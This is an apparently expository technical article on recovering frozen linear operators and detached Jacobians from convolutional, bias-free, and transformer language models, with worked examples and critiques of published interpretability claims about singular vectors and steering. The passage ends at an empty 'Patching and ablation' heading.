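# Recovering the input-dependent linear operators of transformers, recurrent networks and quantized networks

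## What an effective operator is, and how it was recovered from convolutional networks

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a score for each of a thousand labels. Most of its arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which is linear, so doubling the input doubles the result. But the network also has nonlinear units between the multiplications. The most common type in image networks, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Because of these nonlinear units, no single matrix can reproduce the network's output for every input.

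For a given input image, each ReLU either passes its number or blocks it, which amounts to multiplying by one or zero. Replacing the ReLUs with these ones and zeros and multiplying the layers together gives a single matrix that maps the image to the network's output (plus a constant, if the layers add constants). A different image flips some of the ReLUs and gives a different matrix.

Researchers want this matrix because linear algebra offers well-understood ways to interpret it. Each row gives the weight of every input in one output, and each column shows how one input contributes to every output. The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the matrix into pairs of input and output patterns, each with a strength, and so separates the patterns the network passes from those it suppresses. It is less clear how useful these interpretations are, because the matrix may describe how the network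 computes or may be just one of many that happen to produce the right output.

### Definitions

Let $x$ be an input of $n$ numbers and $f(x)$ the network's output of $m$ numbers. An effective operator is a matrix $A(x)$, dependent on the input, for which

$$f(x) = A(x)\,x + b(x),$$

where the bias term $b(x)$ is zero if the network needs none.

This definition alone rules out very little. The matrix $f(x)\,x^\top/(x^\top x)$ satisfies it for any network and any nonzero input, but contains no information about the network beyond its output for that input. Whether $A(x)$ contains more depends on how it is obtained.

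The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ at $x$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. It describes how $f$ responds to tiny changes in the input, so $J(x)\,x$ need not equal $f(x)$.

To find the frozen operator, we run the network on $x$ and record every gate, meaning any factor that the network computes from the input and then multiplies into another signal. With the gates held at their recorded values, the network is linear, or affine if its layers add constants, and its matrix is the frozen operator. We call running the network with these fixed gates, on the same input or another, a replay.

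The product rule of calculus connects the frozen operator with the Jacobian. If $f(x) = A(x)\,x$, then the response to a small step in direction $v$ is

$$J(x)\,v = A(x)\,v + \big(D_v A(x)\big)\,x,$$

where $D_v A(x)$ is the rate at which the operator itself changes as the input moves along $v$. The second term is the operator variation, and the frozen operator leaves it out. *DAVE* (2026), a method for explaining image transformers, starts from the same split and throws the variation away, on the ground that the input gradient mixes two different things.

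### ReLU networks, with and without biases

In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every internal value by $\alpha$ and changes no signs. The same ReLUs therefore stay active, and $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives $J(x)\,x = f(x)$, where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at $x$, wherever the derivative exists. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) use this scaling property to prove the identity in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*.

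A small example makes the pieces visible. Let the network have two inputs, three hidden ReLUs and two outputs, with weights

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & -2 \\ 2 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden units receive 4, −1 and 1, so the second one blocks and the others pass. The output is (2, 9). Put the mask $D = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0, 1)$ in place of the ReLUs and the frozen operator is

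$$A = W_2 D W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $A$ times (2, 1) is (2, 9), as it should be. A small enough change of the input leaves the mask alone, so the operator variation is zero and $A$ is also the Jacobian.

Adding biases of (1, 0, 1) before the ReLUs and (0, −1) at the output leaves the mask and $A$ unchanged at this input, but the output becomes (1, 11). The difference is $W_2 D b_1 + b_2 = (-1, 2)$, which is the contribution of the biases after passing through the masked layers. Srinivas and Fleuret get the same term by treating the biases as extra inputs, so that $f(x)$ equals $J(x)\,x$ plus the product of the biases and the gradient with respect to them. They also count the stored averages of batch normalization (a layer that rescales features using statistics gathered in training) as implicit biases, which they often found to be much larger than the explicit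 ones in practical networks.

### A smooth unit, where slope and gain part

Many newer networks use smooth units such as Swish, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid of the same input, $x\,\sigma(x)$ with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x = 1$, the sigmoid and the output are both 0.731. Freezing the sigmoid at that value and multiplying it by the input reproduces the output. The slope at the same point is $\sigma(x) + x\,\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x)) = 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928$, so multiplying the slope by the input overshoots the output by more than a quarter. The surplus of 0.197 is the operator variation.

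The frozen factor here is the secant gain, the ratio of a unit's output to its input. One could instead keep the slope and add a constant of −0.197, which Srinivas and Fleuret call an implicit bias. Both versions reproduce the output at $x = 1$. At $x = 1.1$, Swish returns 0.825, while the tangent line gives 0.824 and the frozen gain gives 0.804. The slope is therefore the better choice for describing how the unit responds to a small change in input.

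In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) states that a continuous unit's gain, its output divided by its input, equals its slope exactly when the gain is constant on each side of zero. Only ReLU and its relatives, which have one fixed slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones, meet this condition. Other piecewise linear units do not. Hard-tanh, for example, cuts its input off at 1 and −1, so at an input of 2 it returns 1, with a gain of 0.5 and a slope of zero. For ordinary tanh, the difference can be small. At an input of 0.105, Armenta reports a gain of 0.9963 and a slope of 0.9891.

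A further difficulty with gated networks is that a frozen operator always depends on which factor the analyst treats as the gate and which as the signal, because the output doesn't determine this. For example, a unit that multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, outputs 6 at (3, 2). Freezing the first factor gives the operator (0, 3), which attributes the whole output to $x_2$. Freezing the second gives (2, 0), which attributes it all to $x_1$. Both operators return 6, while the Jacobian, (2, 3), returns 12.

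### Three tests of a recovered operator

The obvious way to check an operator is to apply it to the input that produced it and measure the reconstruction error, the difference from the network's real output. This catches mistakes in the code, and Armenta describes one involving dropout, a training technique that silences units at random. If dropout is left switched on, each pass uses a different mask, and on a pretrained AlexNet (an early image classifier) the resulting mismatch was 0.9 times the largest score. But a small reconstruction error is weak evidence of anything beyond the absence of such mistakes. A classifier with 1,000 labels and 150,528 input numbers has an operator with about 150 million entries, and reconstruction imposes only 1,000 equations on them.

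A stronger test is to apply the operator to nearby inputs. In the ReLU example with biases, when the input moves from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5), no unit flips, and the frozen and live networks both return (3, 12.5). At (2, 2.5), the blocked unit becomes active, and the live network returns (8.5, 16) while the frozen one returns (7, 15.5). The operator is exact within the region where no unit flips and wrong outside it, so its practical value depends on how large these regions are compared with the input changes of interest. Swish has no such regions, because its gain changes whenever its input does.

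Finally, one can intervene by blanking out part of the image, setting a hidden unit to zero or forcing a gate open, and compare the result with the operator's prediction. This is the most direct test of faithfulness, the degree to which the operator predicts the network's behaviour under change. Srinivas and Fleuret ran two such experiments, one perturbing pixels according to their importance and the other removing pixels and retraining the network. Their maps did better than those of competing methods in both. These results are limited evidence about the operator itself, because the experiments tested maps derived from it by taking absolute values, rescaling and smoothing. A retrained network may also, as they note, use parts of the input that the original ignored.

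Armenta reports that using the matrix as a guide to counterfactuals (input changes that would alter the classification) failed in all 54 cases tested on pretrained image networks.

A theorem in the same work shows that, for ReLU networks away from the boundaries between regions, the frozen operator and its bias term depend only on the function that the network computes near the input. Two such networks with different weights, or even different architectures, therefore have the same operator at $x$ if they agree in a neighbourhood of $x$. This makes the operator a sound description of what the network does locally, but it cannot distinguish networks that compute the same local function through different internal computations. Distinguishing them requires examining the layers separately or intervening on them.

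### LinearScope

Systematic use of replay on large convolutional networks began with image upscaling. In *Multigrid Backprojection Super-Resolution and Deep Filter Visualization*, Navarrete Michelini, Liu and Zhu (2018) recorded the gain $\sigma(z)/z$ of every nonlinear unit during one run, then froze the gains to obtain $y = Fx + r$, with a filter matrix $F$ and a residual $r$. For a plain chain of layers, $F$ is the product of the weight matrices with the gains multiplied in, and $r$ is the sum of the biases, each carried forward through the later layers.

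Recording has a price. Storing all the ReLU activations would take 58 GB for the classifier VGG-19 and 4,147 GB for EDSR, a large upscaling network, according to Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*. Their solution, LinearScope, avoids the storage. They send two inputs through the network together, the image $x_0$ and a probe $x_1$. At each nonlinear layer the image goes through the ordinary unit $h$, and the probe goes through a linear substitute set by the image:

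$$x_0 \mapsto h(x_0), \qquad x_1 \mapsto G\,x_1 + c.$$

The matrix $G$ and the constant $c$ depend only on the image. The only strict requirement is that a probe equal to the image gives the same output as the image. The substitute for a ReLU is the mask, and the substitute for max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small window, selects the same position as it did for the image. For instance normalization, which subtracts the mean of a feature map and divides by its standard deviation, LinearScope takes both statistics from the image. The layer can discard them once the probe has passed.

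These choices are not unique, although Navarrete Michelini and colleagues say they are. Subtracting a mean is linear, so one could let the probe supply its own mean and freeze only the standard deviation. This would still meet the requirement, but with a different $F$ and a different $r$.

A probe of zeros returns $r$, and a probe with a single 1 at pixel $k$ returns column $k$ of $F$ plus $r$. The LinearScope paper calls the columns of $F$ projective filters and the rows receptive filters. A column describes which output pixels one input pixel affects, and a row describes which input pixels one output pixel depends on.

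Computing the columns of $F$ takes only forward passes. Computing the rows takes a transposed replay, which gives $F^\top y$ for a chosen image $y$ in the output space. The published method uses automatic differentiation for this step, with the deep learning framework supplying the gradient of the probe's output with respect to the probe. The paper's SVD algorithm alternates between $F$ and $F^\top$, so it also depends on automatic differentiation. The differentiation runs through the frozen system, which is already linear, so it never needs the slope of a nonlinear unit. Automatic differentiation is convenient but not strictly necessary, because $F^\top$ is the product of the transposed layers in reverse order, and one could program each of them by hand, using a transposed convolution, the same mask again, or a routine that sends each pooled number back to the position it came from. Anyone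 who has all the columns can also read the rows directly from them.

#### Classifiers

The first result was that the residual $r$ supplies most of a classifier's winning score, which limits how much $F$ can explain about the classifier. Averaged over 100 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the residual's share was 78.5% in AlexNet, 85.5% in VGG-19 and 95.0% in DenseNet-161. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues say that the share rises in architectures with better benchmark results. The fuller table in their supplement supports this for the VGG and SqueezeNet families but not in general. For example, the share is 83.7% in ResNet-34 but 81.1% in the much deeper ResNet-152. The exact shares also depend on where the pixel scale has its zero point, because shifting it moves part of $Fx$ into $r$ without changing the network's behaviour.

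Splitting the residual by layer helped somewhat. In VGG-19, most of it came from the first two layers and the three layers before the fully connected part. In versions trained with batch normalization, it came mainly from deeper layers. The researchers then projected every layer's biases back to the pixels and added them to the pixels' own contributions. The maps for a single label looked random, with positive and negative values side by side. The researchers also assigned each pixel to the label it contributed to most, which they call a pixel-wise vote. The pixels assigned to the winning label lay mostly on the object. The evidence is visual, from a few dozen displayed images, and the paper leaves open whether such pictures help anyone predict a network's mistakes.

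#### Upscaling and image translation

EDSR, which enlarges images fourfold in each direction, suits the method much better. Its residual is small, so $F$ accounts for nearly all of the output. The columns of $F$ are mostly zero except near the corresponding pixel, where they follow the edges and textures of the image. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues compared these columns with those of two other upscalers. Bicubic interpolation is a fixed formula, so its filter should be the same everywhere, and finding that it was provided a useful check on the code. The filters of a four-layer network adapt to the image but follow its geometry poorly. The SVD of EDSR's operator pairs small ripple-like input patterns with recognizable pieces of the picture, such as an eye or a corner. On one graphics card, the researchers could compute more than two rows and columns of this operator per second. *Multi-Grid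 Back-Projection Networks* (2021) later applied LinearScope to an upscaler with more than 20 million parameters and found similar behavior, with filters that are close to bicubic in flat areas but extend for hundreds of pixels along hair and fingers.

The third network, CycleGAN, translates images from one style to another, and its $F$ has strong entries far from the diagonal. In the version that turns photographs into Japanese prints, output pixels across the picture depend on the same area of the input, and the researchers infer that the network copies texture from there. In the version that turns photographs of façades into label maps, single pixels at corners and edges trigger whole window boxes. The researchers attribute the widest filters to instance normalization, because it carries global information about the image.

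That explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's own freezing rule. Once the mean and standard deviation are fixed, the normalization layer multiplies each feature by a constant and passes nothing between pixels, so the distant entries in $F$ must come from the convolutions. Each pixel does affect the normalization statistics, but the frozen replay omits that effect. The published evidence for the copying hypothesis is the shape of the filters. The hypothesis could easily be tested on the live network by editing the source area and checking whether the texture changes elsewhere.

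### The replay recipe, without gradients

Stripped of its implementation, the procedure for a network with $n$ inputs is short.

1. Run the network on $x$ in evaluation mode and record the gain, mask, selection or scale at every nonlinear unit.
2. Replay the network on a vector of zeros with these factors fixed. The output is the bias term $r$.
3. Replay it on the unit vector $e_j$, which has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The output minus $r$ is column $j$ of the operator. Repeat for every $j$.
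4. Check that the assembled matrix times $x$, plus $r$, equals the output from step 1.

In the example with biases, the frozen network returns (−1, 2) on zeros, (−2, 5) on $e_1$ and (3, 5) on $e_2$. Subtracting the output on zeros from the other two gives the columns (−1, 3) and (4, 3), the same matrix as before. The network must be frozen because $e_2$ opens the second hidden unit in the live network, which then returns (6, 6) and would give (7, 4) as the second column.

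When a unit's input and output are both zero, its gain is zero divided by zero, so it has to be set by convention. The 2018 paper sets it to 1 and Armenta sets it to 0. For a ReLU, the output is the same either way, but the operator may differ. If a unit's output is nonzero when its input is zero, as with a plain sigmoid, no gain can reproduce that output, so the unit needs a constant term.

Recovering the full matrix takes one recording run and $n + 1$ replays, however many outputs there are. The replays are independent, so they can run in large batches. Multiplying the operator by a single vector takes only two replays, or one with all constants switched off. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, though, the full matrix takes 150,529 replays. Armenta compared this with the gradient route, which needs one backward pass for each of 1,000 labels, and estimated about 8,475 seconds per image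 for replay and 29 for the gradient route, extrapolating both from partial runs on an ordinary processor. On a smaller input, 64 by 64 pixels, the times were 23.7 and 14.7 seconds. Replay therefore compares worst with the gradient route on large images with few outputs. The difference mostly disappears when the input is small or only some of the columns are needed.

### Networks built without biases

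Biases prevent a network's output from equaling its Jacobian times its input, but one can train networks without them. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) did this for image denoising in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*. They found that ordinary denoisers did poorly at noise levels outside their training range, and that the bias term grew sharply at the same levels. They then removed every additive constant and trained on noise with a standard deviation of at most 10 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), and the network still worked well at 90. This intervention on the architecture is evidence that the bias term of the decomposition affects how well the network generalizes to new noise levels.

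Without biases, each output pixel is a weighted average of the noisy pixels. The weights spread wider as the noise grows and stop at edges. Most singular values of the operator are close to zero, so the network approximately projects the image onto a small set of patterns. The number of patterns falls roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level. Mohan and colleagues caution that their interpretations are "very local", since small changes in the input change the operator.

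Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, extended the analysis by writing the denoiser as shrinkage along the eigenvectors of its Jacobian. They found that these eigenvectors oscillate along contours and within smooth regions, and reasoned that such networks should do less well on images that need a different basis. When they trained denoisers on such images, the networks kept unnecessary components that oscillated in the same way. The operator thus led to a correct prediction about newly trained networks, which is much stronger evidence than a low reconstruction error.

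The approach is still in use. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) applies it to a more modern convolutional design. Arcadia Science's *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology* (2025) describes bias-free ReLU networks that predict traits from genes. On simulated data, where the true effect of each gene is known, averaging the Jacobians over the test set recovered those effects accurately.

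### Three levels of access

Which operator one can recover depends on what one is allowed to touch.

| Access | Procedure | Result | Cost for $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | One backward pass per output | Jacobian; with gates held constant, the frozen operator | $m$ backward passes |
| Internals, no gradients | Replay on unit vectors | Frozen operator and bias term | 1 recording run, $n + 1$ replays |
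| Queries only | Small steps up and down in each input | Approximate Jacobian | $2n$ queries |

*Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning* (2026) describes the two basic gradient operations that a framework offers. A vector-Jacobian product gives one row of the Jacobian and needs a forward pass with stored activations, then a backward pass. A Jacobian-vector product gives one column in a single forward pass and stores nothing. Both differentiate through the gates unless the programmer sets the framework to treat the gates as constants. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, describes how to do this by detaching chosen terms from the gradient. The forward computation stays the same, and an ordinary gradient call returns the modified operator. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method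 to language models and calls the result the "detached Jacobian". Gradients don't help where a network rounds its internal numbers, because the slope of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere.

Replay needs less software support, but the analyst has to find every nonlinear unit and decide how to freeze it.

Query access means sending inputs and reading outputs, with no view of weights, activations or gradients. It is enough to estimate the Jacobian by finite differences. *JaRS* (2026), a method for finding memorized regions in the output of image generators, needs only the Jacobian's row sums within each channel of the image representation, and gets them from two forward evaluations per channel. Estimating the whole Jacobian takes two queries for each number in the input, and the step has to be small enough to stay inside one region, as the wrong column (7, 4) showed.

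For a ReLU network, approximating the Jacobian from queries is sufficient in principle, because the Jacobian is the frozen operator and the output minus $J(x)\,x$ is the bias term. In gated and smooth networks, the Jacobian and the frozen operator generally differ. For a Swish unit, queries just above and just below $x = 1$ give the slope, 0.928, but the frozen operator is 0.731. Dividing output by input recovers 0.731 when the input is a single number, but this does not work with many inputs, and queries alone do not show which internal factors to hold fixed.

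## Transformer language models: freezing attention, gates and normalization

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, a model from Meta with about three billion weights, an embedding has 3,072 numbers. In each layer, attention adds to each token's list a weighted average of information from that token and earlier ones. A feedforward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then adds an output computed from that token's list alone. The last token's list after the final layer is the output embedding. Multiplying it by a table with one row per vocabulary entry gives a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

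The nonlinear parts of these models are smooth, so unlike ReLU networks, the models have no regions where a single matrix stays valid. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, James Golden still recovers an operator by holding one factor constant in every nonlinear layer. The method requires linear layers without biases, a condition many openly released models meet.

### Which factor to freeze

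Each nonlinear layer is the product of a factor that depends nonlinearly on the input and a factor that is linear in it. Golden freezes the nonlinear factor and lets the linear one vary with the input.

| Layer | What it computes | Frozen | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $g \odot x / r(x)$ | $r(x)$ | $x$ |
| Swish | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | $\sigma(x)$ | $x$ |
| GELU | $x \cdot \tfrac12(1+\tanh u(x))$ | $\tfrac12(1+\tanh u(x))$ | $x$ |
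| SwiGLU | $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx) \odot Zx$ | $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ | $Zx$ |
| Attention | $\sum_k a_{jk} V x_k$ | $a_{jk}$ | $V x_k$ |

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry.

RMSNorm divides a list by its root mean square $r(x)$ and multiplies each entry by a learned scale $g$. Take $x = (1, 7)$ with all scales equal to 1. The root mean square is 5, so the output is (0.2, 1.4), and the frozen operator simply multiplies by 0.2. The ordinary Jacobian of the same layer is

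$$\frac{1}{5}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{50}\right) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.196 & -0.028 \\ -0.028 & 0.004 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its product with (1, 7) is zero. This happens at every input, because doubling $x$ also doubles $r(x)$ and leaves the output where it was. (Real models add a tiny constant inside the square root, which makes the result nearly zero instead of exactly zero.)

GELU works like Swish, but its gate is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \tanh u(x))$, where $u(x) = \sqrt{2/\pi}\,(x + 0.044715\,x^3)$. At $x = 1$, the gate and the output are both 0.841. Golden's appendix gives the cubic coefficient as 0.44715, ten times the standard value.

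SwiGLU applies Swish to one linear projection of the input, $Wx$, and multiplies the result by another, $Zx$. In an earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), Golden explicitly treats the whole Swish branch as a constant and lets $Zx$ vary with the input. Most modern language models use a gated product of this kind, so this choice affects nearly every layer of the resulting operator.

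In attention, the weight $a_{jk}$ sets how strongly position $j$ draws on position $k$. The model computes these weights by comparing the two positions and passing the scores through a softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. When the weights are held constant, attention is a fixed weighted sum of linear functions of the vectors at each position. The resulting operator leaves out the comparison that produced the weights, so it cannot be used to explain why the model attended to one token and not another.

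### One matrix per input token

With these factors fixed, an attention step multiplies the list $h_k$ at position $k$ by the matrix $a_{jk} V D_k$ and sends the result to position $j$. Here $D_k$ is the diagonal matrix of the frozen normalization, and $V$ combines the layer's value and output weights. If there are several attention heads, their matrices are added together. The MLP step acts on each position separately, through a product of its weight matrices and frozen diagonals. Both steps add their result to the existing list, so each also contributes an identity matrix.

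Stack the embeddings of all tokens into one long vector, and each layer becomes one large matrix made of blocks, with one block for each pair of positions. Multiplying the layers together and keeping the blocks that lead to the last position gives

$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i^{+}\, x_i,$$

where $y$ is the output embedding and $J_i^{+}$ is the matrix for token $i$. In Llama 3.2 3B each of these matrices is 3,072 by 3,072. It multiplies only its own token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole sequence, because every route from token $i$ to the last position passes through attention weights that other tokens helped to set.

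A single attention step with two tokens shows the arithmetic. Let the embeddings be $x_1 = (1, 7)$ and $x_2 = (1, 1)$, with root mean squares 5 and 1. Let $V$ swap the two numbers in a list, and let the second position attend to the first token with weight 0.25 and to itself with weight 0.75. The normalized lists are (0.2, 1.4) and (1, 1). Attention produces 0.25 times (1.4, 0.2) plus 0.75 times (1, 1), which is (1.1, 0.8), and adding $x_2$ gives (2.1, 1.8). The two matrices are

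$$J_1^{+} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2^{+} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first token contributes (0.35, 0.05) and the second (1.75, 1.75), which again sum to (2.1, 1.8). The ordinary Jacobian, applied to the same two embeddings, gives only (1, 1). Scaling both embeddings doesn't change their normalized versions, so the attention output stays the same and only the direct copy of $x_2$ changes.

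Golden gets the matrices by detaching the frozen factors from the gradient, rather than assembling the blocks by hand. Replay on unit vectors would give the same matrices.

### Reconstruction

The main check uses one prompt, "The bridge out of Marin is the". For Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, Golden compares each number in the output embedding with the detached Jacobian's reconstruction of it. In 64-bit arithmetic, the relative error is on the order of $10^{-14}$. Results are similar for Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 3 4B, and an appendix extends the check to four more model families. The ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction is far from the output.

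The normalization layers explain much of that failure. The final normalization's Jacobian removes the part of any incoming change that lies along the layer's input. If we ignore the learned scales, the layer's output points in the same direction as its input. So when the output embedding is read after that layer, the model's ordinary Jacobian times its input is orthogonal to the vector it is supposed to reconstruct.

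In the earlier version, Golden reported errors of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. The error shrank with the rounding error, whereas an approximation's error would have stayed the same as the arithmetic became more precise, so the algebra is right and the code implements it. A single prompt is enough to check this, because the identity holds for every input by construction. The earlier version also included a 70-billion-parameter Llama compressed to 4 bits, which belongs with the quantized networks.

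### Singular vectors, mostly from one prompt

Golden then applies the SVD to each token's matrix and translates the patterns into words. Golden passes output patterns through the model's vocabulary table, as the model does with an output embedding, and matches input patterns to the token embeddings closest in direction. On the bridge prompt, Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output patterns decode to "most" and "first". The input patterns decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that have no clear relation to the prompt. In the image denoisers of the previous section, by contrast, the paired input and output patterns resemble each other.

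The broadest measurement covers 100 short phrases in two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. It uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The average for the first token is 1.06 in Llama and 1.01 in Qwen, but Qwen's later tokens have higher values than Llama's. Golden concludes that the models work in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces".

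The stable rank alone doesn't support that. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 3,071 singular values of 0.044 has a stable rank of 1.06, yet it doesn't completely remove any input direction. If the embedding is nearly orthogonal to the dominant input pattern, the small singular values can supply most of the output. The direct test would be to keep only the top few patterns and check whether the model still predicts the same token.

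Golden compares the two models on the same 100 phrases. For 21 phrases, the leading pattern in both models lists common continuations. For "To see", both lists include articles and question words. Golden also describes Llama's secondary patterns as more abstract than Qwen's, which fits only 14 of the 100 phrases. For "Will break", Llama's include "confidentiality" and "promises", while Qwen's include "neck" and "dance". Qwen's secondary patterns often contain Chinese words related to the phrase. Golden says this happens in nearly every example, but counts 38 phrases that fit. The Chinese words can be observed directly, whereas the contrast between abstract and direct meaning depends on how a reader interprets short lists of words.

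Because every intermediate output has its own frozen operator, Golden can decode each layer in turn, again using the bridge prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, readable words appear by layer 25, starting with "largest" and "bridge", then "highway" and "exit", and later "coast", "span" and "deck". The predicted word, "only", becomes prominent in the later layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the two strongest patterns begin to turn toward those of the final layer at layer 11, and the stable rank of the combined operator falls with depth. The earlier version also decodes smaller Qwen and Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, but on the same prompt, so the tables cover only one sentence. The decoded words are also open to interpretation. Golden reads the place names in Qwen's last layers (Kuwait, Nile, Edmonton, Saskatchewan and Tulsa) as locations with notable bridges, but a few layers earlier the same column has "Saddam",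 "Mosul" and "Elvis".

### A matrix that passes the same tests

The previous section mentioned a matrix that reproduces any output without containing anything else about the network. For a sequence of tokens it takes the form

$$B_i = \frac{y\, x_i^\top}{\sum_k |x_k|^2}.$$

The product $B_i x_i$ is $y$ times token $i$'s share of the total squared length. The shares add up to 1, so $\sum_i B_i x_i = y$ exactly, for any network that produced $y$.

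In the two-token example, the total squared length is 50 + 2 = 52. These matrices attribute 50/52 of the output, about 96%, to the first token merely because its embedding is longer. The frozen operator attributes (0.35, 0.05) of the output (2.1, 1.8) to that token. Both methods reconstruct the output exactly, but they attribute most of it to different tokens.

The comparison is more damaging to the evidence from the singular vectors. Each $B_i$ has a single nonzero singular value, so its stable rank is exactly 1. Its output pattern is $y$, which decodes to the model's own top predictions, and its input pattern is $x_i$, which decodes to the input token. A matrix built from only the input and the output therefore already has low stable rank, output patterns that decode to likely next words, and input patterns that decode to words in the prompt.

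The same construction works for every intermediate layer, with that layer's output in place of $y$. Its output pattern then decodes to the same words as the logit lens, a common technique that applies the vocabulary table directly to the layer's activations. The logit lens is therefore the useful baseline for the layer tables. If the leading pattern gives the same words, the operator has added nothing to them. A matrix with one nonzero singular value cannot produce the second and third patterns, or the unrelated tokens among the input patterns, so anything the detached Jacobian reveals beyond the output itself must be in these or in how the Jacobian responds to change.

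### Either branch of a gated layer will do

Unlike $B_i$, the detached Jacobian contains the model's weights. But the weights don't determine it completely, because a gated layer multiplies two signals and either one can be treated as the gate, as with the product $x_1 x_2$ in the previous section. Suppose a SwiGLU unit has input (1, 2), with the first number going to the gate and the second to the other branch. The gate is Swish(1) = 0.731, so the output is 0.731 × 2 = 1.462.

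- Freezing the gate branch gives the row (0, 0.731). Its product with (1, 2) is 1.462, all of it from the second number.
- Freezing the other branch at 2, and the sigmoid inside Swish at 0.731, gives the row (1.462, 0). The product is again 1.462, all of it from the first number.
- Freezing only the sigmoid leaves both branches live. The gradient is then (1.462, 0.731), and the product is 2.924, twice the output.

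Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, prove that this doubling is general. With only the sigmoid frozen, a gated MLP's output quadruples when its input doubles, and for any such function the gradient times the input is twice the output. To correct this, they halve the gradient through the product. In this example the gradient becomes (0.731, 0.366), and multiplying it by the input gives 1.462 again. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same equal split, but any two shares that add up to 1 would work.

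So each gated layer has at least two exact operators. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, so the whole model has more than 268 million exact operators even if one branch is frozen throughout each layer, and infinitely many if one allows splits.

The operators predict different outputs when one of the two numbers is set to zero. Setting the first number to zero closes the gate, so the real output falls to zero, but the operator with the frozen gate predicts no change. Setting the second number to zero also brings the output to zero. The operator with the frozen gate predicts this correctly, while the other operator predicts no change. The half split predicts 0.731 in both cases. Removing either factor of a product removes the whole product, so no division of credit that adds up to the output can predict both removals.

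Attention allows some of the same choice about what to freeze, although the alternative is less natural. If no score is zero, one can write each attention weight as its score times the ratio of weight to score, then freeze the ratios, keys and values and let the query vary. The result also reproduces the output, but attributes it to the token that supplies the query.

### Do the real weights settle the matter?

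In Golden's defense, nobody proposes to use arbitrary matrices. A frozen operator is a product of the model's actual weights and numbers recorded from the actual run, which excludes $B_i$ and nearly everything like it. The detached Jacobian also reproduces every intermediate layer, but this does not strengthen the defense, because a chain of matrices of the $B_i$ type, each mapping one layer's stacked lists to the next layer's, does the same. The weights constrain the operator, but one still has to choose the branches, and only an intervention can show whether a given choice describes the computation.

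#### Steering

Golden's intervention is to use the matrices as steering operators. From a phrase such as "The Golden Gate", one computes the detached Jacobian $J_L^{+}(x_{\text{steer}})$ of an intermediate layer $L$. Then one runs a new prompt and replaces that layer's output $f_L(x_{\text{new}})$ with the mixture

$$\lambda\, f_L(x_{\text{new}}) + (1-\lambda)\, J_L^{+}(x_{\text{steer}})\, x_{\text{new}}.$$

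The published results cover three prompts, one for each of three models, and Golden calls them pilot results. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B's response to a question about a trip to Arizona still mentioned the Grand Canyon, but included a plan to hike a trail there called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge". Gemma 3 12B's response to a question about New York included a nonexistent Broadway show named after the bridge.

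Golden takes this as validation that the operator captures real semantic representations, and argues in a later forum comment that the operators steer well because they are exact. Exactness can't be the reason, because the operator is guaranteed to be exact only on the steering phrase, and steering applies it to a different prompt. The uninformative matrix is equally exact and would probably steer the model too. When multiplied by a new prompt's embeddings, it returns the steering phrase's activations, scaled up or down, and adding such a vector to a layer is the standard way to steer a language model.

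Llama's beginning-of-text token gives a more specific reason to suspect that the operator acts as a fixed vector. Llama places this token before every prompt, and Golden reports that the first token's matrix has the largest singular values. Multiplying that matrix by the token's embedding gives the same vector whatever the new prompt contains. A fair test would compare the operator, over many prompts, with a fixed vector of equal length and with operators that freeze the other branch.

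#### Patching and ablation

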